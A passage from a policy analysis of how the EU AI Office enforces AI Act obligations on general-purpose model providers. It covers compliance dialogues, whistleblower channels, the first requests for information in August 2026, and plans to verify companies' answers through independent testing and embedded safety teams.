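The AI Office plans to start with technical compliance dialogues rather than penalties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice". In them, the AI Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risk. If the dialogue is not enough, the AI Office may use its formal powers. It had already held such dialogues for a year before August, and expected them to continue or intensify.

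This approach suits small mistakes about timing. If the fictional developer delivered its Model Report eight business days late because a committee met after the launch, a conversation would probably prevent a repeat. The approach is less suited to deliberate delay, because a dialogue is confidential and has no fixed end, so a company could keep discussing a missing assessment while still selling the model. The AI Office could prevent this by setting a date after which it will send a formal request.

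People outside the AI Office can also alert it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. Businesses that build systems on someone else's model also have a channel, and Mondaq notes that Article 89(2) gives them the right to complain that the model's provider has infringed the Act. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, which is for alleged infringements by providers of AI systems.

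Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of these sources for checking compliance with the timing rules. A customer may notice that a model has changed, but usually only an employee knows that the company skipped the test it should have run first. The AI Office promises to treat what whistleblowers report as confidential.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they began, when it sent requests for information to providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

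The AI Office therefore cannot have sent them on 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. That later date probably comes from an announcement by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, mentions a LinkedIn post by her from the previous weekend, 29–30 August.

The requests covered two subjects. The safety questions, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), concerned:

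- protection against theft of models by people or by other AI systems, including safeguards for physical infrastructure;
- the access that companies give external evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

The other questions were about copyright and the training data summaries that every provider must publish. Mondaq reports that these questions went to companies that had not published a detailed summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

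Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of requests. Mondaq and Nemko Digital say that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. But in October, Virkkunen said that the safety requests had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" was most likely the total for both sets, which matches Regnier's description of requests to more than 30 companies in two areas.

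The Commission did not name the recipients of the requests at first. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, quoted Virkkunen as confirming that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The AI Office can question companies that never signed the code, such as the Chinese recipients. Nemko Digital adds that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Whether a provider received a request therefore does not show whether the AI Office thinks it complies.

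It is also unclear whether the requests were legally binding. Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Regnier using a similar phrase to explain why the Commission would not name the companies. The dpa report, however, describes them as binding. Part of the confusion may come from the rules for AI systems. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request under those rules, but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes requests as legally binding and says that a company can be fined for ignoring one, so a provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to reply.

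The reported safety questions and the code's timetable both cover external evaluation and monitoring. None of these accounts mentions questions about when companies confirmed their Frameworks or finished their assessments. The AI Office may not have needed to ask for some of those dates, but it cannot tell from its own files whether a company ran every test it promised in its Framework.

Virkkunen said that the AI Office had enclosed guidance on external evaluations with the requests. She also warned that competition might lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. Arab 48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The requests did not establish that any company had broken the law.

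### Checking the answers independently

A company's written reply is its own account, so the AI Office may have to test the model or inspect the original records to verify it. That work requires people with the right skills. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let the AI Office repeat a company's tests instead of relying on the company's own results. They might also make companies more willing to provide access to their models, since insecure testing would add to the risk the Office is trying to control.

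Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies. For checking compliance with the timing rules, this could be more useful than another document request. A team member on site in December could see whether the fictional developer ran its test on the 26th and whether anyone acted on the result. But a team that works alongside a company's staff for months may start to share their assumptions about what is normal. Rotating its members would reduce that risk, though the AI Office would still need other staff to review the team's reports.
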